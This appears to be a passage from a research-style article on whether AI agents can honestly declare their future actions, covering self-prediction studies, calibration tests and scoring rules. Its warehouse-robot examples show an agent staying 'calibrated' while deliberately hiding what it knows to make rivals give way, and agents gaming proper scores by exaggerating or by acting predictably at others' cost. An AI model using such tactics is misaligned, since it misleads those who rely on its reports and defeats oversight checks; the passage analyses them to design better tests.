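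Training a model on its own record works better, within limits. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict their own "acquiescence gap", which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the gaps themselves, by 0.27 for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B, so a trained model's predictions can partly describe its behaviour before training. An engineer would have to measure the behaviour again afterwards, and perhaps keep retraining and measuring until it stops changing. The training also gave no broad improvement on the nine original evaluations.

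### Studies that found privileged access

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reached a more favourable conclusion with models that are now old. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing out any reasoning first. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On types of question that neither had trained on, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% against 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% with more training examples, so adding more would not have closed the gap.

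In a task about listing animals, models trained to predict their own behaviour gave probabilities close to how often they produced each answer, although their training examples had shown only the most likely one. Their calibration error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for a model trained on another model's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

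This self-knowledge was limited. The models could not predict the length of their own responses or the main character of a story they would write. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would give in to a user's pushback. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Binder's results on sycophancy agree fairly well with Blandfort and Pawar's.

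Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that, without any fine-tuning, models were generally better at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them (*p* = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of their own upcoming answers and recognising which of several similar prompts had produced a text. The models included Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-4o.

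One task tested whether models could predict a more distant outcome, their choices after reasoning. Naphade and colleagues had models reason through each ethical dilemma ten times to estimate how likely they were to choose each option. They also asked the models to predict these likelihoods without reasoning and, separately, to give an immediate answer. GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model has access to its own long-term behaviour. However, the request for a prediction mentions step-by-step reasoning, which may simply lead the model to consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gives this explanation some support, because the request spread the model's attention more widely over the text. Asking how AI models in general would decide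 after reasoning would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they test different abilities. Binder and Naphade mostly ask about one response to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar ask about a rate over many situations. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's training on Llama 3.3 70B, its accuracy on single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. They hypothesise that a model already computes something about its next response while reading the prompt, so training only has to teach it to report this. On this hypothesis, the model never computes its average behaviour over many situations at once, so it has nothing comparable to report.

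The studies also use different controls. Binder and colleagues compare a model's self-predictions with those of one other model trained to imitate it, and Naphade and colleagues compare self-predictions with other models' predictions. Neither study makes the two comparisons that Blandfort and Pawar's self-reports failed, which were with answers about AI agents in general and with the average behaviour of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models can, but argues that such results don't demonstrate any explicit awareness of how they process information. An agent receiving a declaration can rely on good predictions whether or not the model has that awareness.

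A declaration falls between the two kinds of task. It concerns one occasion, like Binder's questions, but whether the robot crosses between 10 and 20 seconds from now depends on a long series of actions and on what other robots do. The agent doesn't need to forecast its next action, because it can choose the action first and then announce it.

### Knowing the situation and acting on it

Choosing before announcing works only if the choice lasts until the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how choices form in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and made it choose one of four directions immediately.

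In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 35% to the move it finally made. By the last quarter, this had risen to 92%. The model's preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. An agent that announces its action at the start of its reasoning will therefore probably revise it. When the model explicitly stated a decision, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). An operator who can interrupt the model this way could forecast its move before the model writes it.

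A model can switch moves even after it has settled on one. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A message from another robot might have a similar effect if it enters the model's reasoning.

In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The model had nothing to gain by doing this, unlike language models that break promises in games. Three examples from one small model in one simple world don't show how common the problem is.

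Stronger models' decisions may match their stated probabilities more closely. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They used the probability answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and predicted the decisions from it. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models' decisions were much less predictable.

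These were single decisions about outside facts, not long series of actions, but they suggest that an observer may learn more by asking an agent about the world than about itself. For example, "How likely is it that the aisle is blocked?" could be a better question for our robot than "Will you cross?"

### Confidence in success

Much of the work on agents' confidence is about whether an agent will complete its task, and agents tend to be overconfident about this. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the differences were not always significant.

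Averages can hide how confidence changes during a task. In an experiment in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 300 questions by searching for information, and at each step estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. It was about 17 percentage points too pessimistic at the first step and 32 points too optimistic at the sixth, which few runs reached. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall calibration error was only 0.125. A simple formula that used only the step number had an error of 0.046, although it was slightly worse at telling successes from failures. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an agent that revises its declaration during a task may become overconfident just when receivers expect the revision to be more reliable.

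In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) estimate an agent's probability of success from the trace of its run instead of asking the agent. A language model assigns a probability to each token it produces. From these probabilities, their method computes 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps and how steady it is within each step. A simple statistical model, trained on past runs with known outcomes, then converts the features into a probability of success. They tested the method on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, two gpt-oss models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B.

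On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the calibration error was 0.454 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.102 for the trace method. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, the errors were 0.656 and 0.031. But the chance that a successful run received higher confidence than a failed one rose only from 61% to 64%. Most of the gain on that test came from correcting the general level of confidence, not from better predicting which runs would succeed.

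The method also works less well on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on simple factual questions and applied it to GPQA, the error was 0.304, three times as high as when they trained it on GPQA itself. Training on seven sets of questions together worked better, with an error of 0.118 on a new set of tasks for AI assistants.

None of these methods would give the second robot a forecast of the first robot's route. The first robot could assign a 95% probability to delivering the pallet without being able to predict whether it will use the junction or go round. The trace method also uses the whole run, so its estimate comes after the crossing. An engineer could train a similar model on the early part of each run to predict the route, but would need a record of routes as well as of successes.

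### Using a record instead

A record of what the agent did after earlier announcements probably supports a better envelope than the probability it states. Suppose the agent has announced 200 times that it would take the junction, each time with 90% probability, and did so 150 times. Its next such announcement should carry a probability of 75%, whatever probability the agent states. For crossing times, the conformal rule can set the width of the window from the errors in the model's past predictions, as it would for any other predictor.

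The record has to come from similar situations. Blandfort and Pawar scored only cases where they estimated that two measurements of the same behaviour would have a correlation of at least 0.5. That is about double what the models achieved when predicting themselves from the exact questions. Their outside model did much worse than a repeat measurement would, because it had to extrapolate from the record to new conditions. On the airline test, its predictions had a slightly negative correlation with actual behaviour (–0.12). When an operator has no record for a situation, using one from similar models often works, but it would have failed on that test too.

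Estimating how often an agent takes a rare action requires a long record. If an agent has never entered a closed aisle in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without entering one. The operator should also keep separate records for different settings. Blandfort and Pawar treated the same model with and without reasoning as two entries, since reasoning changed its behaviour as well as its predictions. When the operator replaces or retrains the model, the old record may no longer apply, regardless of any obligations the agent has to those who relied on it.

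## How to score envelopes for calibration and honesty

The simplest way to check the warehouse robot's declarations is to count how often it crossed inside its window. The count shows whether its 90% can be trusted on average, but not whether its windows were narrower than necessary, whether it failed when failure was worst for others, or whether it believed what it declared.

### Counting misses

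A calibrated robot that makes 100 independent declarations at 90% should miss about 10 times. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so 7 or 13 misses would be unremarkable. A robot that conforms only 80% of the time will miss about 20 times, with a standard deviation of 4. A record with 15 misses could easily come from either robot.

The number of declarations it takes to tell the two apart, with about a 5% chance of error in each direction, is

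$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ is 0.9, $p_1$ is 0.8, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the last 5% of a bell curve. The answer is about 133 declarations. Over that many, the 90% robot averages 13 misses and the 80% robot 27, so a receiver can set the threshold at 19 misses. Telling a 90% robot from an 85% robot takes about 470 declarations.

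Consecutive declarations provide less evidence than independent ones, because whatever makes one miss usually makes the next miss too. Suppose the robot sends ten messages on each of ten trips, and any two results from the same trip have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 messages then provide only as much information as about 18 independent ones (100/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). The standard deviation of the number of misses rises from 3 to 7, so 20 misses are no longer alarming. Counting trips is safer than counting messages, though even trips may not be independent if, say, the floor was wet all afternoon.

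A test like this needs no access to the sender's method. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, ran one on Redfin, an American property website that labels a home "hot" if its secret algorithm gives at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, 53.1% had an accepted offer within two weeks. Treating the homes as independent puts that result 17 standard deviations below 70%. This overstates the evidence, because the homes were all on sale in one county in the same few weeks, but the gap would still be almost four standard deviations if they were equivalent to only 100 independent homes.

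### Charging for width

A robot can hit a 90% conformance target exactly with useless windows. It could declare "0 to 40 seconds" on nine trips and, on the tenth, a one-second window that it knows it will miss.

The usual remedy is the interval score, which charges for width as well as for misses. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, trace it back to work from 1968 and 1972. For a window from *l* to *u*, declared with probability 1 − α, and an actual crossing at time *x*, the penalty is

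$$S=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

The robot's score is the width of its window in seconds, plus 2/α for every second by which it misses. For a 90% window, α is 0.1, so each second outside adds 20. Lower scores are better.

| Declared window | Robot crosses at 15 seconds | Robot crosses at 22 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 seconds | 10 | 50 |
| 0 to 40 seconds | 40 | 40 |

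If the robot keeps to the narrow window nine times in ten and is two seconds late the tenth time, its average penalty is 14, compared with 40 every time for the padded window.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Suppose the robot moves the end of its window one second later. This adds 1 to the penalty on every trip and removes 20 on each trip where the robot is at least that late. The extra second therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the chance of being that late is above 1 in 20. So the best window leaves a 5% chance of crossing too late and, by the same reasoning, a 5% chance of crossing too early. This is the window the robot got earlier by simulating 1,000 runs and cutting 50 from each end.

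### Scoring actions and paths

Some declarations concern a choice instead of a time. The robot might give a 70% chance of going straight on, 20% of turning left and 10% of waiting. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, define the two most common scores for this case:

$$S_{\log}=\ln p_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{quad}}=2p_i-\sum_j p_j^2$$

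Here $p_i$ is the probability that the robot gave to the action it then took. Both scores are rewards, so higher is better. If the robot goes straight on, it gets −0.36 on the log score and 0.86 on the quadratic score. If it waits, it gets −2.30 and −0.34.

The log and quadratic scores differ most in how they treat certainty. If the robot gives a 0% chance of entering a closed aisle and then enters it, its log score is minus infinity, and its average stays at minus infinity however well it behaves afterwards. The quadratic score never falls below −1. A warehouse might want the harsher log score for closed aisles, but then it can't use the average to compare robots.

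A linear score, which rewards the robot with $p_i$ itself, is not proper. The robot's expected score is 0.54 if it honestly declares 70%, 20% and 10%, but 0.70 if it declares that it is certain to go straight on. Gneiting and Raftery found the same problem in about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, whose typical errors were 1.55 times as large as the spread of the forecasts implied. When they multiplied the spread by different factors, four proper scores were best at factors between 1.6 and 2.4. The linear score was best at 0.05, which would have made bad forecasts look almost certain.

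For a whole path, one option is the energy score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give it as

$$S=\mathbb{E}\,\|Y-y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Y-Y'\|$$

Here *y* is the path the robot took, and *Y* and *Y′* are two paths drawn independently from the distribution it declared. Again, a lower score is better. If the robot sends 50 simulated paths, a receiver can work out the first term by averaging their distances from the real path, and the second by averaging their distances from one another. The second term gives the robot some credit for declaring its uncertainty. Without it, the robot would do best to declare a single path somewhere in the middle.

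Suppose the robot is equally likely to pass one metre to the left or one metre to the right of the centre of a rack. If it declares exactly that, its energy score is 0.5 whichever way it goes (lower is better). If it declares a single path through the centre, it scores 1. If it declares a bell curve centred on the rack with a standard deviation of one metre, it scores about 0.6. The energy score therefore penalises the bell curve only slightly for putting most of its weight where the robot can't go.

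A tube is easier to score, because the only measurement needed is the robot's largest distance *s* from its declared path. If the tube has a half-width *r* and the robot gives a 90% chance of staying inside, the penalty is *r* + 10 × max(*s* − *r*, 0). A robot that declares a half-width of 0.8 metres and strays 1 metre from its path receives a penalty of 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8.

### Testing by situation and by stakes

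Separate records for light and heavy loads would expose the robot that declares 90% for both. This is a test of conditional calibration, which asks for a match within each situation *g* as well as overall:

$$\Pr(\text{conform}\mid \text{declared } q,\ \text{situation } g)=q$$

Intervals can have good average coverage and width but still be poorly matched to the uncertainty at each step. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose uncertainty changed at every step and compared three ways of issuing 95% intervals. Over 100,000 forecasts, all three covered the outcome between 94.98% and 95.08% of the time. One method's intervals were on average 5% narrower than those computed from the true distribution at each step, but its interval score was 11% worse because it achieved that narrower average by issuing its narrowest intervals when the uncertainty was greatest.

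Situations also differ in how much others have at stake. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 declarations at 90% and misses 100 times. It misses 50 times on the 900 trips when nobody is near the junction, and 50 times on the 100 trips when another robot is relying on it. Its conformance rate is exactly 90% overall, but only 50% when another robot is relying on it.

To measure the stakes, we need to know what the receiver would have done differently. Say the second robot can drive at full speed and arrive just after the window closes, or slow down, which adds 2 seconds. If it drives at full speed and the first robot is late, it has to brake hard and loses 15 seconds. If the first robot declares a 10% chance of being late, full speed adds 1.5 seconds on average and is the better choice. If the first robot is actually late 20% of the time, full speed adds 3 seconds on average, so the second robot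 loses 1 second per trip by believing the declaration.

Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that this loss, which they call regret, equals the calibration score when the score is built from the receiver's own loss function. The same error can therefore matter to one receiver and not to another. A robot carrying glass, which loses 60 seconds if it brakes hard, would slow down at either 10% or 20%, so it loses nothing if it is told the wrong one of the two.

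A forecaster that is calibrated in the long run under the quadratic score is provably calibrated under every bounded proper score. Its forecasts are then safe to act on, whatever losses the receiver faces. But of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one can be more informative under the quadratic score and less informative under another. A warehouse that wants to rank its robots should therefore choose a score that reflects the losses that misses cause there.

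If a perfectly calibrated robot is tested separately in 20 situations, with a 5% false-alarm rate in each, it will fail one test on average, and each test needs about 130 declarations of its own. It therefore makes sense to choose a few situations in advance, starting with those where others rely on the robot most. The receivers should record their stakes before the outcome is known, because they will tend to exaggerate them after a miss.

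### Scoring revised declarations

Suppose the robot revises its declaration twice and crosses 27 seconds after its first message. All times in the table count from that message, and each window has a 90% probability.

| Message sent at | Declared window | Lead time to middle of window | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 to 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 150 |
| 12 seconds | 18 to 26 seconds | 10 seconds | 28 |
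| 22 seconds | 25 to 29 seconds | 5 seconds | 4 |

If the warehouse keeps only the final version, the robot gets an excellent score of 4, even though the second robot had already braked in response to the first version. The warehouse should score all three versions and keep a separate average for each lead time. A receiver that needs ten seconds to change its route can then ignore the average for a five-second lead time.

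The warehouse should measure lead time to the middle of the declared window, not to the actual crossing. Sorting by the actual crossing would move late trips into the longer lead times and make early declarations look worse than they were. The warehouse should also count at most one message per trip at each lead time. Otherwise the robot could offset a bad declaration by sending twenty easy ones.

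A withdrawn declaration still needs a score, unless one of its stated conditions, such as an emergency stop, excused the withdrawal. A robot that never crosses has no crossing time to put into the formula, so the warehouse needs a convention, such as treating the trip as a crossing at 60 seconds.

The direction of the revisions also matters, because a good forecaster revises often but not in a predictable direction. If the robot's windows usually move five seconds later between the first message and the last, it should have added five seconds at the start.

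### How satellite operators test their uncertainty

Satellite operators already publish declarations with stated uncertainty, and there is an established way to test them. In its handbook on avoiding collisions in orbit, NASA (2026) asks operators to publish predicted orbits that include all known manoeuvres, seven days ahead for low orbits and ten days ahead for others. Operators should issue a new prediction three times a day for satellites that come below 500 kilometres, and for any satellite as soon as they plan a change of course. Each prediction has about 100 points per orbit, and each point has a covariance, a matrix that describes how large the position errors are expected to be in each direction and how they vary together. In effect, the operator declares an ellipsoid around each predicted position.

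NASA asks for the covariance to be realistic, and NASA (2023), an earlier edition of the handbook, explains how to check. The analyst takes the error ε, the difference between the predicted position and the best later estimate of where the satellite was, and uses the declared covariance *C* to compute the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2=\varepsilon\,C^{-1}\varepsilon^{\mathsf T}$$

The distance *d* measures the error in units of the declared uncertainty. Suppose a satellite was 200 metres off along its track, 20 metres off in height and 10 metres off sideways, and the declared standard deviations were 100, 20 and 10 metres. If the errors are uncorrelated, *d*² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

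One value of 6 proves little. But if the covariances are realistic, many such values should follow the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose average is 3. An average of 12 would mean that errors are about twice as large as declared, since √(12/3) = 2. An average well below 3 would mean that the operator is padding the declared uncertainty.

The average can still mislead, because a mixture of tiny and enormous errors can also average 3. NASA therefore recommends comparing the whole distribution with the expected curve, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between the two. The analyst rejects the covariance only if a fit this poor would occur by chance less than 5%, 2% or 1% of the time, depending on the threshold chosen.

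This gives the operator the benefit of the doubt, and a short record will usually pass. With a very long record, the test can fail a covariance over trivial differences, so NASA suggests repeatedly testing random samples of about 50 values. It also prefers Cramér–von Mises to a statistic that gives more weight to extreme errors, because bad data often produce outliers. That is reasonable for tuning an orbit model, but extreme errors are the dangerous ones for a neighbouring satellite, and an outlier might be an unannounced manoeuvre. The neighbour's operator would want to know which outliers the analyst removed and why.

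The test can also be run separately for each lead time. *Earth Observing System Covariance Realism*, a paper on a group of NASA satellites, describes computing the statistic at each point to which the covariance is projected, so an analyst can see if a prediction is realistic for the first day but not for the fifth. Robots that send one another Gaussians, as in *AID*, could use the same test. For positions on a flat floor, which have two dimensions, the statistic should average 2.

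A prediction can pass a calibration test without being sharp. A wide covariance isn't a cautious choice, because spreading a satellite's possible positions over a larger volume can lower the computed chance of a collision.

### A good record without knowledge

Calibration is easier to achieve than it looks. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain for each wet day and 0% for each dry day. The other forecasts 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

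The second forecaster knows how often it rains, but *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. It describes forecasting as a game in which the forecaster picks a method and an opponent, Nature, picks a sequence of events. If the method involves no chance, Nature can prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. If the forecaster may randomise, it can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence.

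A forecaster can achieve calibration by using a fixed list of probabilities for rain, say 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and recording how often it rains after each. A forecast of 0% can never have been too high, and 100% can never have been too low. So the list must contain either a forecast with an accurate record or two neighbours, the lower of which has been too low and the higher too high. If there is an accurate forecast, the forecaster repeats it. Otherwise, it picks between the two neighbours at random. Rain would make the lower one's record worse and the higher one's better, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the expected changes roughly cancel out. A robot could use this method to attach probabilities to its windows without consulting its own plan.

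The quadratic score exposes such a forecaster. For a single event it is equivalent to the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The average Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score}=\text{calibration}+\text{refinement}$$

The calibration part measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. Both forecasters in the rain example get 0 for calibration, but the first gets 0 for refinement and the second gets 0.25. Foster and Hart conclude that anyone looking for expertise should test forecasters by Brier score, not calibration score.

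They also show that a receiver can correct bad calibration by using the robot's record in place of its stated probability, which in the long run reduces the Brier score to its refinement part. A receiver can't correct bad refinement this way, because the message never contained the needed information. So a miscalibrated robot that distinguishes its good trips from its bad ones is more useful to the receiver than a calibrated robot that doesn't.

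### A good record without honesty

A robot that knows what it will do can hide this and stay calibrated by declaring the same probability for different cases, as Jain and Perchet's weather forecaster did. Guo and Shmaya study a sender who is penalized for miscalibration and wants the receiver to act in a certain way, such as buying a product. To adapt one of their examples to the junction, suppose a company wants rival robots to stay out of the junction as often as possible, and the rivals give way only if its robot is at least 50% likely to cross. The robot knows on each trip whether it will cross, and it will do so on 25 trips out of 100.

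Suppose a robot makes 100 trips, crosses on 25 of them, and knows before each trip whether it will cross. If it declares this truthfully, its rivals give way 25 times. Suppose it instead declares "50%" on the 25 trips when it will cross and on 25 when it won't, and "0%" on the remaining 50. Its declarations are still perfectly calibrated, because it crosses on half of the "50%" trips and none of the "0%" trips, but its rivals now give way 50 times. Every "50%" is dishonest, because the robot knew whether it would cross.

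The rivals can trust "50%" only if the robot has no incentive to say it even more often. Guo and Shmaya subtract a penalty λκ from the sender's payoff, where κ is the average gap between what the sender declares and what is true, and λ is the penalty per unit of that gap. In this example, each extra false "50%" lowers the robot's payoff by λ/2 but gives it one more chance that the rivals give way. The robot therefore gains nothing by cheating as long as the rivals give way with a probability of at most λ/2. When λ is 1, they can give way to half of the "50%" declarations, and the company gets 25 clear junctions. When λ is 2 or more, they can give way to all of them, and the company gets 50.

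So a heavier penalty for miscalibration makes the robot more believable without making it reveal more, which benefits the company here. Guo and Shmaya contrast this with older models of lying, in which the sender has to name the actual state of affairs and can avoid the penalty for lying only by disclosing everything.

A proper score penalises the company's robot. Its average Brier score is 0.125, and full disclosure would have given it 0. But an outsider who sees 0.125 can't tell whether the robot was hiding something or didn't know. To find out, the outsider needs evidence of what the robot planned or expected when it sent the message.

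The planner's log is the obvious source of evidence. With each declaration, the robot could send a cryptographic fingerprint of its current plan and estimate. The fingerprint reveals nothing at the time, but it lets an inspector check later that nobody has altered the log. If the planner had computed a 30% chance of crossing and the robot declared 90%, a single log entry can be enough to show the discrepancy, without 130 declarations or even the outcome of that trip.

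A dishonest operator could make the robot log a false plan as well. The inspector can test for this by checking whether the logged plans predict the robot's behaviour, since false ones probably won't. Language-model agents are harder to inspect because they may have no explicit plan to log. The closest substitute is their written reasoning, which some experiments use to record private plans, but this record can quickly go out of date, as it did with the small model that changed its preferred move six times while reasoning.

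Without a log, the warehouse can still give the robot a reason to be honest by rewarding it according to a proper score. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the guarantee of honesty assumes a prediction cannot influence its outcome, but the robot decides when to cross.

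## How scoring changes an agent that controls the outcome

A weather forecaster who wants a better score has to learn more about the weather. The warehouse robot can instead make itself easier to predict, because the outcome depends on its own driving and on how others respond to its message.

### The reward for being predictable

Suppose the robot has to declare its route before it can see the traffic. It can go through the junction or go round, and each turns out to be the better route on half its trips. If it adapts to the traffic, its honest declaration is 50% for each route. This earns 0.5 on the quadratic score, where higher is better. Now suppose the robot heads for the junction regardless, and only a blocked aisle forces it round on 5% of trips. Its honest declaration is 95% and 5%, which earns more on average:

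$$0.95\,(2\times0.95-0.905)+0.05\,(2\times0.05-0.905)=0.905$$

The 0.905 in the brackets is 0.95² + 0.05². Both declarations are honest and perfectly calibrated, but the robot gains 0.405 points by ignoring the traffic, even if adapting to it would save everyone time.

Whether the robot makes this trade depends on what a point is worth to it. Let *w* be the value of one point, *G* the average score of a policy that the robot declares honestly, and *V* the policy's average task value. The robot prefers the predictable policy when

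$$w\,(G_{\text{predictable}}-G_{\text{adaptive}})>V_{\text{adaptive}}-V_{\text{predictable}}$$

If the worse route is six seconds slower and the predictable robot takes it on 45% of trips, the robot loses an average of 2.7 seconds per trip. It gains by ignoring the traffic once a point is worth more than about 6.7 seconds (2.7/0.405). If most of the delay falls on other robots, a much smaller reward is enough. Switching to another score will not help, because strictly proper scores in general give more points when the outcome is closer to certain, as Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

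*Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) describes a worker who tells an employer whether she will take a photograph by day or by night. There is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Working by day is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain, while working by night is worth 0, 5 and 8 respectively. The employer also pays her for her declaration, using a proper score with a maximum of α. When α is 5, she does best to declare a 90% chance of working by day and to work by day unless it rains. When α is 10, she does best to declare 100% and work by day even in the rain, forgoing the 8 that night work would be worth. She switches to the second strategy when α reaches about 8.5.

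Her declaration comes true in both cases. Oka and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper score, the declaration that pays best overall is always one that the worker will still want to carry out once she sees the weather. Under any other score, this fails for some workers. The score distorts her behaviour, but once she has chosen a plan, she earns most by declaring it truthfully. The distortion reduces her task value by at most α, the most that the employer pays.

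The proof assumes that she knows the chances of each kind of weather. In simulations where agents met an unexpected situation, higher rewards made them more likely to choose an action their declaration had allowed for. But higher rewards also led them to allow for fewer actions in their declarations.

### When the declaration changes the outcome

The employer's response makes no difference to Oka's worker, but the robot's chance of crossing depends on how others respond. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this influence with a function *f*. If a forecaster reports probabilities *p*, the outcomes then have probabilities *f*(*p*). Researchers call such forecasts performative. A forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning it is still accurate after the forecaster announces it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a receiver can safely plan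 around them.

Suppose that other robots make way more often when our robot sounds more confident. If it declares a probability *p* of crossing in its window, its real chance is

$$f(p)=0.6+0.25\,p$$

The only fixed point, where the declared chance equals the real one, is 80%, which earns an average quadratic score of 0.68. If the robot declares 95%, its real chance rises only to 84%, but its average score rises to 0.70. A small exaggeration lowers the score very little, because a proper score is nearly flat around the true probability. It also moves the real chance further from 50%, which raises the score by more than the mismatch lowers it.

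Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem is general. For every strictly proper score, they can find a function *f* whose only fixed point is not the best report. If *f* is a random smooth function, then under mild conditions the best report almost never coincides with a fixed point, except perhaps where it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%. They also prove a limit on the error of the best report:

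$$\|p-f(p)\|\le\frac{L_f\,L_G}{\gamma}$$

$L_f$ is the most the real probabilities can change per unit of change in the report. $L_G$ is the steepest rate at which an honest forecaster's average score rises as the outcome becomes more certain, and γ reflects how sharply the score penalizes misreports. In our example, $L_f$ is 0.25 and the limit is 12.5 percentage points. The robot's actual error is 11.25 points.

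For a forecast with two outcomes, a designer who knows $L_f$ can choose a score that makes the error as small as desired, but the penalty for a small misreport then varies greatly with the probability being forecast. With the score that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, keeping the error within 0.01 when $L_f$ is 0.25 makes this penalty about 19 times as large near 67% as near 50%. When $L_f$ is 1, it is about 130,000 times as large. They prove that any score this accurate has this kind of imbalance.

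When there are three or more outcomes, as for a robot that can go straight on, turn or wait, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. The smallest error a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to $L_f$ when $L_f$ is small.

In simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues tried 948 random linear functions. The average distance between the best report and the real probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases it was more than 0.138. They conclude that errors above 5% to 10% are common in this setting, though the responses of real robots may be very different from random functions.

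### What carries over to an agent's own actions

Oesterheld's forecaster can influence the outcome only through its report, so it has to exaggerate to make the outcome more certain. Our robot can drive differently and then declare the truth, as Oka's worker does. The robot is therefore still fully rewarded for being predictable, but it has an incentive to misreport only where the outcome depends on how others respond.

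The robot's declaration is often useful because the robot can influence the outcome. If it falls behind and speeds up to cross inside its window, it makes its declaration true, which is what the second robot needs. A forecaster who influenced an outside event, such as a bank failure, to make a forecast come true would be manipulating that event. Fixed points are still a good test for the robot, because its declaration should match what it will do after others have heard it.

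There can be more than one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in a town where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. The expected quadratic score is 0.82 for both 10% and 90%, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run less likely. At the junction, either "I will cross" or "I will wait" could come true if the other robots adapt to it. The robot should choose between them by their task value, because the two may score equally or the worse one may score higher.

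How other robots respond can also change which action is best for the robot. Suppose it declares a 50% chance of using the junction, and other robots keep clear just in case. The junction is now free more often, so crossing becomes the better choice on 70% of trips. Sending the declaration has made it inaccurate, even though it was sincere. To be accurate, the robot has to work out a probability that will still be right after the others respond.

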